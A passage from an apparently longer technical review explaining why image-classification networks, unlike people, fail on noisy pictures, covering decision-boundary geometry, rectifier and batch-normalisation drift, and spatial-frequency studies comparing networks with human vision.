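An efficiency of 4% means that the ideal observer could match the person while using only 4% of the pixels. Internal noise doesn't explain the low efficiency, because the noise on the screen was strong enough to swamp it. Efficiency depended heavily on the size of the silhouettes. The large ones were about three times as wide as the small ones and gave the ideal observer many more pixels to combine, but people made relatively poor use of them. People therefore seem limited in how well they can combine pixels. Tjan and colleagues also attribute the low efficiency to uncertainty about where the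 object is and difficulty in detecting that anything is there.

Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, rejected another possible explanation for low human efficiency, that people make poor use of fine detail. The researchers removed the high spatial frequencies from the pictures, so that the ideal observer couldn't use them either, and human efficiency did not improve.

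The exact percentages don't carry over to photographs. Nobody can store every possible picture of a dog, so photograph recognition has no ideal observer of this simple kind. The results also come from only two trained observers. But the experiments make it unlikely that people cope with noise by using nearly all the information in a picture. Standard networks did worse than people even though people probably waste a great deal of that information.

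### Noisy pictures in the brain

If pooling protects people from white noise, the protection should be strongest in the later visual areas of the brain, where receptive fields are large. Jang and colleagues tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 11 people and kept the data from eight. Participants saw 16 pictures from eight categories, each shown clean, in white noise and in correlated noise. The noisy pictures had an SSNR of 0.4, meaning they were 40% image. Each picture flashed on and off for four seconds while participants judged whether it showed something living. Participants were right at least 95% of the time in all three conditions.

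The researchers then trained a computer program to use the activity in one brain area to tell which category a person was looking at. They trained it only on responses to clean pictures and tested it on responses to clean and noisy ones. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the early visual areas, V1 to V4, the program did best with clean pictures, worse with white noise and worst with correlated noise.

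In the higher areas, its accuracy did not differ significantly between pictures with white noise and clean pictures. Correlated noise did more harm than white noise in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds strongly to objects, and in the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to buildings and scenes. In the fusiform face area, the difference between the two kinds of noise was not significant.

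Pooling predicts this pattern, which also agrees with people's lower recognition thresholds in white noise. But the evidence is weaker than it may look. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss in the higher areas, especially since the program was less accurate there even for clean pictures. The white and correlated noise were again not matched in strength, so stronger white noise might have done as much damage.

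### Inborn or learned?

The eye's optics don't depend on practice with noisy pictures, but the way the brain pools and interprets signals could be inborn, learned or both. Recognition in difficult conditions improves for years. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, in which children became considerably better at recognising objects in pixel noise between ages three and five, and adults did better still. According to *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, recognition in noise, clutter or unusual lighting doesn't reach the adult level until at least age ten. The brain connections that may carry prior knowledge back to earlier visual areas also develop throughout those years.

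This fits with Huber and colleagues' finding that children aged four to six already cope with distortion better than networks trained on ImageNet. Children can start well ahead of a standard network and still improve. But we can't tell from age alone how much of the improvement comes from learning and how much from maturation, because a ten-year-old has both a more developed brain and more experience than a four-year-old. Older children also pay better attention and are more familiar with the objects.

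Training adults avoids part of this problem, since their brains have largely stopped growing. In Jang and Tong's second experiment, 16 people trained on 400 noisy pictures of animals and another 16 trained on 400 noisy pictures of objects. Everyone in the animal group got better at recognising new animals in noise, and 13 of the 16 people in the object group got better at recognising new objects. People improved only on the category they had practised, though the evidence for this is strong in the animal group and only marginal in the object group.

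Unlike people, standard networks given the same practice also improved on the category they hadn't practised, though less than on the one they had. Jang and Tong then trained new copies of the networks on both kinds of picture in moderate noise, until the networks did about as well as people had at the start. After that, practice with strong noise helped these networks only on the practised category, as it did people. In one network, VGG-19, Jang and Tong traced the general improvement to the early layers and the specific improvement to the late ones. The network improved by similar amounts on both kinds of picture when only the first four layers could change, but mostly on the practised kind when only the last seven could.

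Jang and Tong infer that people's early visual processing was already well tuned to noise before the experiment, and that practice refined later stages. Their networks show that experience could produce this early tuning, but people born with it would presumably respond to practice in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that adults can learn to see better in noise, but much weaker evidence about where their original robustness came from.

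In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the work of Jang and colleagues, Thompson (2021) regards it as an open question how experience makes vision robust. She doubts exposure alone is enough, because Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one distortion could still fail on another that looks very similar to people. She therefore thinks human vision probably has further built-in tendencies that affect how people generalise to degraded pictures, and that current networks and training methods lack them.

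## How can random noise push a network to a wrong answer?

We can treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its colour values, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions. Adding noise moves the point. A network's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes, and noise causes an error when it moves the point across that surface.

It is puzzling that random noise often pushes a network to a wrong answer, because nearly all of the noise should be harmless. White noise with standard deviation σ moves a picture a total distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, but it typically moves the picture only about σ along any one direction, including the shortest path to the boundary. With n = 150,528, √n is 388, so only about 1/388 of the movement is towards or away from the boundary, and the noise is almost at right angles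 to the shortest path.

### A flat boundary

The simplest classifier to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For two categories, let g be the score of the right category minus the score of the wrong one:

g(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The answer is right when g is positive and wrong when it is negative. The boundary, where g = 0, is flat. Its distance from the picture x is d = g(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

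Adding noise e changes the score difference to g(x) + w · e. The term w · e is a sum of n independent random amounts, the i-th with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|. Their variances add up to σ²‖w‖², so the noise shifts the score difference by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖.

The answer becomes wrong if this shift is more negative than −g(x). Dividing both by σ‖w‖ gives the error rate μ:

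μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A boundary at a distance of σ gives an error rate of 16%, one at 2σ gives 2.3%, and one at 3σ gives 0.1%. The error rate depends only on how σ compares with the distance to the boundary. The number of dimensions doesn't affect it, even though most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

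Ford and colleagues give the example of 32 by 32 pixel pictures, which have 3,072 colour values. If a linear classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noise pattern is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 long, which is 24 times that distance.

For the larger pictures, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.08, the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, implies that the boundary is 0.19 away from the picture. Changing just one of the picture's 150,528 colour values by 47 of the 255 grey levels moves it the same distance. Random noise can therefore cause errors if the boundary is extremely close to the picture.

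### How well real networks fit

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error by changing the picture in many small steps, each chosen to make the network more likely to fail. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to what the formula predicts. The search can miss a nearer error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

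For one CIFAR-10 picture, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For the panda photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so if noise rarely produces the answer "indri", the boundary there must curve away from the picture.

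Errors in random noise were a less accurate predictor of the distance to the boundary for networks trained on designed perturbations. On CIFAR-10, one such network's boundary was farther away than predicted. Another network, trained this way on handwritten digits, became more robust to small designed changes but did no better in random noise.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared how far a picture must move in a random direction to reach the decision boundary with the shortest distance to it. They proved that for a nearly flat boundary, the random direction takes about √n times as far, where n is the number of input dimensions, and they called this a "blessing of dimensionality". In their example, noise had to be clearly visible before the network VGG-F mistook a cauliflower for an artichoke.

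That is consistent with the large losses in the laboratory, because the length of the noise, σ√n, also grows with √n, so the two factors cancel. If the boundary is 0.2 away and √n is 388, random noise has to move the picture about 0.2 × 388 = 78, which takes a σ of only about 0.2, slightly more than severity 3 in ImageNet-C. The network is much more robust to random noise than to designed perturbations, but still fragile compared with a person.

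Fawzi and colleagues also tested perturbations that were partly random. They picked m random directions and searched for the smallest harmful change that combined them, which should be √(n/m) times the shortest distance. For VGG-F and VGG-19, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.04 times the prediction, for m between a hundredth and a quarter of n. But even the smallest m was about 1,500, whereas a noise pattern is a single direction, and the proof for a single direction requires a much flatter boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived similar bounds for several kinds of purely random noise and found that they accurately predict the robustness of deep networks.

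The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, applies to a boundary of any shape. It implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of a picture's noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, although they are about 5.54 from the original picture. A flat boundary keeps noisy copies as far from errors as the theorem allows. Ford and colleagues measured these distances in five networks and found them already close to the limit, so only a lower error rate in noise could move errors much farther away in those networks.

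The converse of the theorem is false. Even if a picture has an error very close by, the network can still classify it correctly under almost all random noise if the region of wrong answers is small or curves away from the picture.

### Why is the boundary so close?

The formula links the distance to the boundary with the error rate, but doesn't explain why the boundary is near. One explanation is that training determines a network's answers only for pictures like those in the training set. Clean photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. Noise moves a picture out of that part, to places where training did nothing to keep the network's answer the same.

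In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this idea with drawings, because nobody can say exactly which sets of pixel values count as a natural photograph. Their network had to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew the curves, so they knew the right answer for every drawing and could make as many as they liked. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet's training set has, and it got 98.75% of new drawings right.

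They then searched for harmful changes to the pixels. Changes with a pixel distance of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.9%. When they allowed only changes that turned one genuine drawing into another, accuracy stayed at 94.8% or higher, whatever the size of the change. The boundary was therefore close to most drawings, but mainly in directions that led away from anything the program could draw. Training on 66 million clean examples had not moved the boundary farther away. Adding Gaussian noise during training removed most of the errors from small pixel changes.

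The experiment used designed changes to simple line drawings, so it only indirectly supports the explanation for random noise in photographs. But it makes it unlikely that more clean examples of the same kind would alone fix the problem.

### When every picture becomes a bottle

In the linear case, noise randomly shifts the scores around their clean values. If there are only two categories, a picture that the classifier gets right without noise can't go wrong more than half the time, because every noise pattern is as likely as its negative, and the two can't both push the picture across the same flat boundary. With many categories, the total error rate can be higher. If ten boundaries were each one standard deviation of the noise away, and noise crossed each independently, the chance of crossing none of them would be 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. The wrong answers would be spread over ten categories,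 though.

In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, at a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of pictures and GoogLeNet did so for 86%. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. Only one picture in sixteen showed a bottle, and the same share showed a dog.

Geirhos and colleagues measured this bias with entropy, which shows how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i. The entropy is 4 bits when the answers are spread evenly over 16 categories and 0 when every answer is the same. If 92% of the answers go to one category, the entropy is at most 0.7 bits. At noise widths of 0.6 and above, the entropy for AlexNet and GoogLeNet was close to 0 bits, while people still spread their answers over the categories.

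The answers the networks gave most often didn't match the category frequencies in their training data, and usually differed between networks and between kinds of distortion. So the networks weren't just guessing the most common training category, which would be sensible when a picture holds no information. Jang and colleagues also found that standard networks favoured a few categories, which were "hare", "cat" and "couch" in white noise and "hare", "owl" and "cat" in correlated noise.

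Jitter alone doesn't easily explain why the network answered "bottle" so often. If each category had a single linear score, jitter could make "bottle" win at most half the time for any picture the network didn't already call a bottle. The limit is higher in this experiment because Geirhos and colleagues merged several ImageNet categories into each of their 16, but 92% would still be surprising.

A recent experiment with only two categories avoids that complication. *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) compared six compact networks that tell open eyes from closed ones, a task used in monitoring drivers. On clean pictures, MobileNetV3 mistook 4% of open eyes for closed and ShuffleNetV2 mistook 11%. With Gaussian noise of 10 grey levels, half the strength of ImageNet-C's lowest severity, both networks classified every open eye as closed. Symmetric jitter in a linear classifier could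 have made it misclassify little more than half of the open eyes.

The direction of the bias depended on the network. EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientFormer-L1 drifted towards "open", although Florez-Zela trained all six networks on the same pictures by the same method. DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer, lost accuracy gradually and did not collapse even at 40 grey levels. The test used only eye pictures and had no human comparison, but it shows that some networks developed after 2017 also collapse.

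### How noise acquires a direction

Rectified units, a standard component of these convolutional networks, may turn random noise into a systematic bias. A rectified unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so noise that averages zero beforehand no longer does after passing through it.

Suppose a unit's input would be 0 for the clean picture, and noise adds a Gaussian amount z with standard deviation s. Half the time z is negative and the output is 0. The other half it is positive and averages about 0.8s. The mean output is therefore:

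½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8s = 0.4s (exactly s/√(2π))

Noise makes a unit with a clean input of zero active on average, when it should be silent. The effect is smaller for units whose clean inputs are further from zero. If s is the standard deviation of the noise at the unit's input, a clean input of s raises the average output from s to 1.08s, and a clean input of −s raises it from 0 to 0.08s. The average output rises in all three cases, whatever the image.

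Averaging the rectified outputs over more of the picture doesn't remove this drift. If 64 such units have independent noise, their average output varies by only about 0.07s, but its mean is still 0.4s. If the network instead averaged the 64 inputs before rectifying, the noise would shrink to s/8 and the drift to 0.05s. A typical convolutional network rectifies after every layer of small filters, so the drift starts before the network has averaged over a large area. This may partly explain why standard networks, unlike people, coped worse with white noise than with correlated noise.

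Max-pooling also adds an upward drift. This operation, which AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the VGG networks use, shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The largest of four independent noise values is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the noise's mean.

Later layers then receive much the same extra activity for every picture. If their weights connect that activity to "bottle", the score for "bottle" rises every time. Stronger noise raises the score further and hides more of the object, until the network labels nearly every picture "bottle". In another network, with different learned weights, the noise would raise the score for a different category.

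The arithmetic for a single unit is certain, but its role in the collapse is an inference, because these experiments recorded the networks' answers and did not trace the bias to particular units. Geirhos and colleagues suggest another, compatible explanation, that networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

### Noise and batch normalisation

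Researchers have measured such shifts directly in networks that use batch normalisation, which keeps each feature in a standard range. A feature here is the map of responses that one filter produces. For each feature value x, the network calculates:

(x − m) / t

where m is the feature's mean and t its standard deviation. The network then rescales the result with two learned numbers. During training, it calculates m and t from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards, it uses stored values that describe the clean training set.

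Noise makes the stored values m and t inaccurate. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures. Normalisation turns these into 0 and 1, the values the next layer was trained on. If noise raises the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 2, normalising with the stored values gives the next layer a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Recalculating m and t from noisy pictures brings the mean and standard deviation back to 0 and 1, without labels or changes to the network's weights.

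In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated the batch normalization statistics separately for each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did the same with only 32 pictures at a time.

| Network and test | Accuracy with stored statistics | Accuracy with recalculated statistics |
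|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions (Schneider and colleagues) | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C (Schneider and colleagues) | 26.7% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50, all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, 32 pictures (Benz and colleagues) | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 in Gaussian noise of severity 3 (Benz and colleagues) | 33.4% | 62.3% |

ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures right. Noise lowered its accuracy by 49 percentage points, and recalculating the statistics recovered 15 of them, or about 30%. The repair did better on CIFAR-10, where it closed just over half of the gap between the standard network and a ResNet-20 that Benz and colleagues trained on the same noise, which reached 87.6%.

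Schneider and colleagues conclude that corrupted pictures still contain the features a network relies on, since correcting the features' mean and spread makes them useful again. This can only partly explain the effect of noise, because most of ResNet-50's performance loss on noisy pictures remained after the correction.

Wrong statistics can cause many errors on their own. Schneider and colleagues adjusted networks' statistics to noisy pictures, then tested the networks on clean ones. The error rate averaged 93.6%, even though the weights were unchanged. With statistics adjusted to weather effects, such as snow and fog, it was 43.7%. When networks with statistics from clean pictures were tested on corrupted ones, the error rate rose with the size of the shift in the statistics.

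The repair works only if the network sees several pictures with the same kind of damage. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, the error rate hardly moved, from 61.1% to 60.9%. With few pictures, the new statistics are unreliable, and it helps to blend them with the stored ones:

blended mean = (N × stored mean + k × new mean) / (N + k)

Here k is the number of new pictures and N sets how much weight the stored values get. With N = 16 and a single new picture, the new mean gets only 1/17 of the weight, yet ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 71.4. Without blending, the network needed about eight pictures to do better than the stored values. The gain disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, which suggests that noise and other damage shift their statistics much less.

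Networks without batch normalisation also do badly on corrupted images, so it is not the root of the problem. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it, and these had mean corruption errors of about 72. That was slightly better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but far worse than the 62.2 it reached after the repair. They suspect that features shift in these networks too, but there are no stored statistics to correct. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were also designed before batch normalisation, so outdated statistics can't explain why the original versions mislabelled images as bottles and dogs.

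They might explain some of the bias in the eye experiment. The five networks that developed a strong bias all use batch normalisation, at least in part, and DeiT-Tiny doesn't. But DeiT-Tiny differs from them in many other ways, and Florez-Zela did not test recalculated statistics.

Benz and colleagues split the repair into its two parts, correcting the mean and correcting the spread. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, correcting only the mean raised ResNet-20's average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while correcting only the spread raised it to 79.3%. This suggests that an upward drift in the mean doesn't do all the damage, though the averages cover every corruption and not just noise. On ImageNet-C, correcting either one alone made ResNet-50 perform worse than it did with no repair, but correcting both helped.

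They also found that the early layers matter most. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, correcting only the first third of the network raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly higher than correcting the whole network did. Correcting only the last third raised it to 74.5%.

The repair made the networks more vulnerable to designed perturbations. Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and errors from designed perturbations are two forms of the same phenomenon. The results of Benz and colleagues suggest that random noise also does separate damage by shifting features in the same way across many pictures. A nearby boundary and a systematic shift can both contribute to an error, since a small shift is enough to move a picture across a boundary that is already close.

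### From layer to layer

To see where in a network the damage builds up, Jang and colleagues recorded the pattern of activity in each of VGG-19's 19 layers for a clean picture and for the same picture in noise, then calculated the correlation between the two patterns. A correlation of 1 means that noise left the pattern's shape intact. For each layer, they found the threshold SSNR (the picture's share of the mix of picture and noise) at which the correlation reached 0.5. A layer with a lower threshold keeps its clean pattern in stronger noise.

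They compared a standard VGG-19 with one they had also trained on noisy pictures. The table shows the average change in the threshold from one layer to the next.

| Network | Change per layer in white noise | Change per layer in correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-19 | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| Noise-trained VGG-19 | −0.017 | −0.002 |

In the standard network, noise disturbed each layer slightly more than the one before. The threshold rose by 0.008 per step, or about 0.14 over 18 steps. In the noise-trained network, white noise disturbed the later layers less, and the threshold fell by about 0.3 in total, while correlated noise stayed almost equally disruptive throughout. This is the pattern to expect if the noise-trained network averages over larger and larger areas, which cancels mainly white noise.

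Noise distorted the response patterns in the standard network's later layers more, but those patterns still separated the categories better than the early ones did. Jang and colleagues tested this by training a separate classifier on each layer's responses to clean pictures, then measuring how much noise it took to lower the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Classifiers trained on later layers tolerated more noise because those layers carry more information about categories. A rising threshold therefore doesn't mean that the object became harder to identify from the network's responses.

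The two networks' thresholds were similar in the first few layers and began to diverge at the fourth. This is consistent with the finding that early statistics matter most, because the first third of a 50-layer network extends well past its fourth layer. Jang and colleagues also compared the two networks' weights and found that those in the first layer and the last two had hardly changed, while those in between had changed noticeably. The noise-trained network thus had nearly the same first-layer filters as the standard one but had learned to combine their outputs differently.

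## Do networks rely on fine detail that noise destroys?

A nearby decision boundary makes a network fragile, but we can't tell from it which features of the picture the network was using. A common explanation for why noise defeats networks is that they depend on fine detail. Fur, fabric and foliage have fine patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows. Standard networks learn these patterns, while people mostly go by coarser ones. White noise swamps the fine patterns first, so it removes evidence that networks need and people don't. The explanation works only if each of these claims is true, and researchers have tested most of them separately.

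### What white noise buries first

Because the waves in a photograph weaken roughly as 1/f, their power, which is the square of their strength, falls roughly as 1/f². Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, note that the exponent is close to 2 but varies a little with the kind of image. White noise is equally powerful at all frequencies, so if f₀ is the frequency where its power matches the picture's, then:

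picture power / noise power = (f₀/f)²

The picture has 16 times as much power as the noise at a quarter of f₀, but only one-sixteenth as much at four times f₀.

Stronger noise lowers f₀, the frequency at which the picture and the noise have equal power. The noise's power grows with σ², so f₀ is proportional to 1/σ. If f₀ is 50 cycles per image (50 pairs of light and dark stripes across the picture) at σ = 0.08, it falls to between 10 and 11 cycles at σ = 0.38, the top severity in ImageNet-C.

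The ratio applies to single waves, but a sharp edge consists of many waves whose peaks line up, so it can stay visible even where each wave is weaker than the noise. Noise also adds random fine detail as well as hiding what is there, and a network that relies on fine detail will respond to it.

### Does fine detail predict the category?

Yin and colleagues measured how well a network can classify images from fine detail alone. They took the Fourier transform of each ImageNet photograph, set the low frequencies to zero and turned the result back into a picture. These pictures were so faint that they had to boost the contrast to make them visible in print. A network trained and tested on such pictures got more than 50% right, compared with 76% for a standard network on complete photographs and 0.1% for guessing.

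Coarse patterns were informative too. Photographs stripped of all but their lowest frequencies looked like blobs of colour, yet a network still scored above 30% on them. Information about the category is therefore spread over the whole range of frequencies, and ordinary training does not teach a network to ignore any of it.

Fine detail did much worse in a CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019). *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes training one ResNet-18 on the coarse part of each picture and another on the fine part, then testing both on complete pictures. With the split at 12 cycles per image, the network trained on coarse parts scored 75% and the one trained on fine parts scored 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. But complete pictures contain strong coarse patterns that were missing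 from the second network's training, and these may have interfered with its use of fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested their network on the same kind of picture it was trained on, so their result is a fairer measure of how much information fine detail holds.

### Do standard networks use it?

Jo and Bengio removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 pictures by deleting all waves above 11 cycles per image. They judged by eye that the objects remained easy to recognise, but did not test this. A 200-layer network trained on unfiltered pictures misclassified 5.2% of unfiltered test pictures and 23.4% of filtered ones. A 92-layer network misclassified 25.8% of the filtered pictures.

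They also trained the 200-layer network on filtered pictures only. Its error rate was 7.1% on filtered pictures and 6.4% on unfiltered ones. The finest detail therefore improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though removing it lowered the accuracy of a network trained on unfiltered pictures by 18 points.

*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compares networks with people on a ten-category task. On the most strongly filtered pictures, people were fairly accurate, while a network trained only on unfiltered pictures did very poorly. A network trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered pictures beat people by about 10%. A third network started with filtered pictures and moved on to sharper ones. It ended up no better on filtered pictures than the network that had never seen any, so it had apparently lost what it learned at the start.

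Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the fine part alone but incorrectly from the coarse part, which looks almost identical to the original. They selected these examples, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. A test of an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene, suggests that coarse patterns usually matter more. The detector's score fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when it was given only the coarse part of each picture, and to 10.7% when it was given only the fine part.

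Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used an optimisation program to find the frequencies that a network needs. They put an adjustable filter, with one weight for each frequency, in front of a trained VGG11. The program made the weights as small as possible while keeping the network's performance the same. A few frequencies per picture were enough, and pictures reduced to those frequencies looked like unrecognisable textures. When the researchers removed those frequencies and kept all the others, they could still recognise the objects, but the network's accuracy dropped by about 45%.

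However, the program fitted each filter to one picture and knew the right label. With so many weights to adjust, its filters may push the network towards the right answer instead of only isolating the frequencies it normally uses. The important frequencies also differed between categories, so "fine detail" is at best a rough description of them.

How much a network depends on fine detail also varies with the images it is trained on. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated how much a tiny change at each frequency alters a network's training loss, the penalty for wrong answers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. Results from CIFAR-10 therefore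 probably overstate how much ImageNet networks depend on the finest detail.

### One wave at a time

Yin and colleagues developed a method called a Fourier heat map to find out which frequencies of noise do the most harm. They start with a pattern U that contains a single wave, with one frequency and one direction. They scale it to a fixed pixel distance v and add it to a picture x or subtract it, at random:

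x′ = x ± v · U

They do this for each colour separately and for many test pictures, and record the network's error rate. Then they repeat this with other waves. Each wave has its own position on the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges, and the colour at that position shows the error rate.

Standard networks made many errors everywhere on the maps except in a small area around the centre. If only the finest detail made them vulnerable, the errors would be concentrated near the edges. The main ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per image in each direction, where a wave is about seven pixels long, while the finest possible wave has 112 cycles. Even within this range, some single waves with v = 15.7 pushed the standard ResNet-50's accuracy below 30%, so it was very sensitive to patterns much coarser than the grain of white noise.

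Noise-trained networks made far fewer errors than standard networks at higher frequencies, but slightly more at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with random noise limited to a band of frequencies and always scaled to the same pixel distance. The noise-trained network did much better in high-frequency noise, but made more than twice as many errors as the standard network in the narrowest low-frequency band.

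A heat map shows the frequencies at which added patterns reduce a network's accuracy, but these aren't necessarily the frequencies the network uses to recognize objects. A network may react strongly to a frequency that carries little information about the object.

### How wide is the frequency channel?

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared people and networks using critical-band masking, which adds noise to images in one band of spatial frequencies at a time. The less noise it takes to spoil recognition, the more the observer depends on that band.

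The researchers reduced 1,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs to 20% contrast and added Gaussian noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and some pictures had no noise. Fourteen people, working online with no time limit, and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and took the curve's width at half its height as the width of the observer's frequency channel.

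The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and covered roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow channels for letters and stripes. The networks' channels were typically two to four times as wide, ranging from 2.30 octaves for the vision transformer ViT-B to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 trained on designed perturbations. Each octave is a doubling, so a four-octave channel spans a 16-fold range of frequencies, compared with a twofold range for people.

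A wide channel is especially harmful in white noise. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 15% of the white noise's power lies between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and about 80% lies above that. Higher octaves contain more possible waves, so each octave has four times as much white noise power as the one below. A channel that reaches one octave higher than the human one therefore lets in five times as much white noise. Correlated noise with a 1/f² power spectrum has equal power in every octave, so the same extension only doubles the noise let in. This fits the finding that people's advantage over networks is larger in white noise than in correlated noise.

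However, the networks' channels also extended to lower frequencies than the human channel, which a preference for fine detail can't explain. People also don't rely only on the broadest shapes, because waves of 28 to 56 cycles are only four to eight pixels long at this picture size.

Part of the difference in width may come from how Subramanian and colleagues calculated it. They scored thresholds on a scale where each extra point means the threshold is half as much noise, and their channel excludes frequencies that score below half the peak. Suppose a person scores 2 at the most sensitive frequency and 0.5 at another. The second frequency falls outside the channel. A network four times as sensitive at every frequency would score 4 and 2.5, so the second frequency would fall inside. General fragility can therefore make a channel look wider, even if the network depends on the same frequencies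 as a person.

The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variance between networks in shape bias, another way in which networks differ from people. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture point to different categories. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variance, and networks with narrower channels had more shape bias.

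The more a ResNet-50 was trained on designed perturbations, the better it resisted them and the wider its channel became. This contradicts the idea that narrowing the channel would make networks more robust. Subramanian and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find out whether the channel causes robustness.

### Does removing fine detail protect a network?

Filtering out high frequencies before an image reaches the network provides a causal test, because it removes both fine detail and fine noise. Yin and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 behind a low-pass filter, which lets only low frequencies through, and another behind a high-pass filter that removed just 1% of the frequencies. They compared these with a standard network, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise (σ between 0 and 0.4), and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes tuned for accuracy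 on clean pictures. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for each kind of damage, averaged over the five severities.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 44.9% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| High-pass filter | 75.0% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Noise-trained | 74.3% | 69.6% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
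| AutoAugment | 77.3% | 58.0% | 54.1% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

The low-pass filter improved accuracy on noisy pictures, as the explanation predicts, but only by four points. That is surprisingly little, because the filter kept only a 45-by-45 square of the 224-by-224 frequencies, or 4%, and so blocked about 96% of the noise's power. This cut the noise's standard deviation to a fifth, leaving about 0.08 even at the top severity. The network with the filter still lost an average of 22 points compared with its own accuracy on clean pictures, while the standard network lost 31 and the noise-trained one lost 5.

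These figures show that a network can ignore fine detail completely and still be far from robust. They don't show that coarse noise causes two thirds of a standard network's losses. The filtered network could use only coarse patterns, so low-frequency noise probably hurt it more than it would hurt a network that can also use finer ones.

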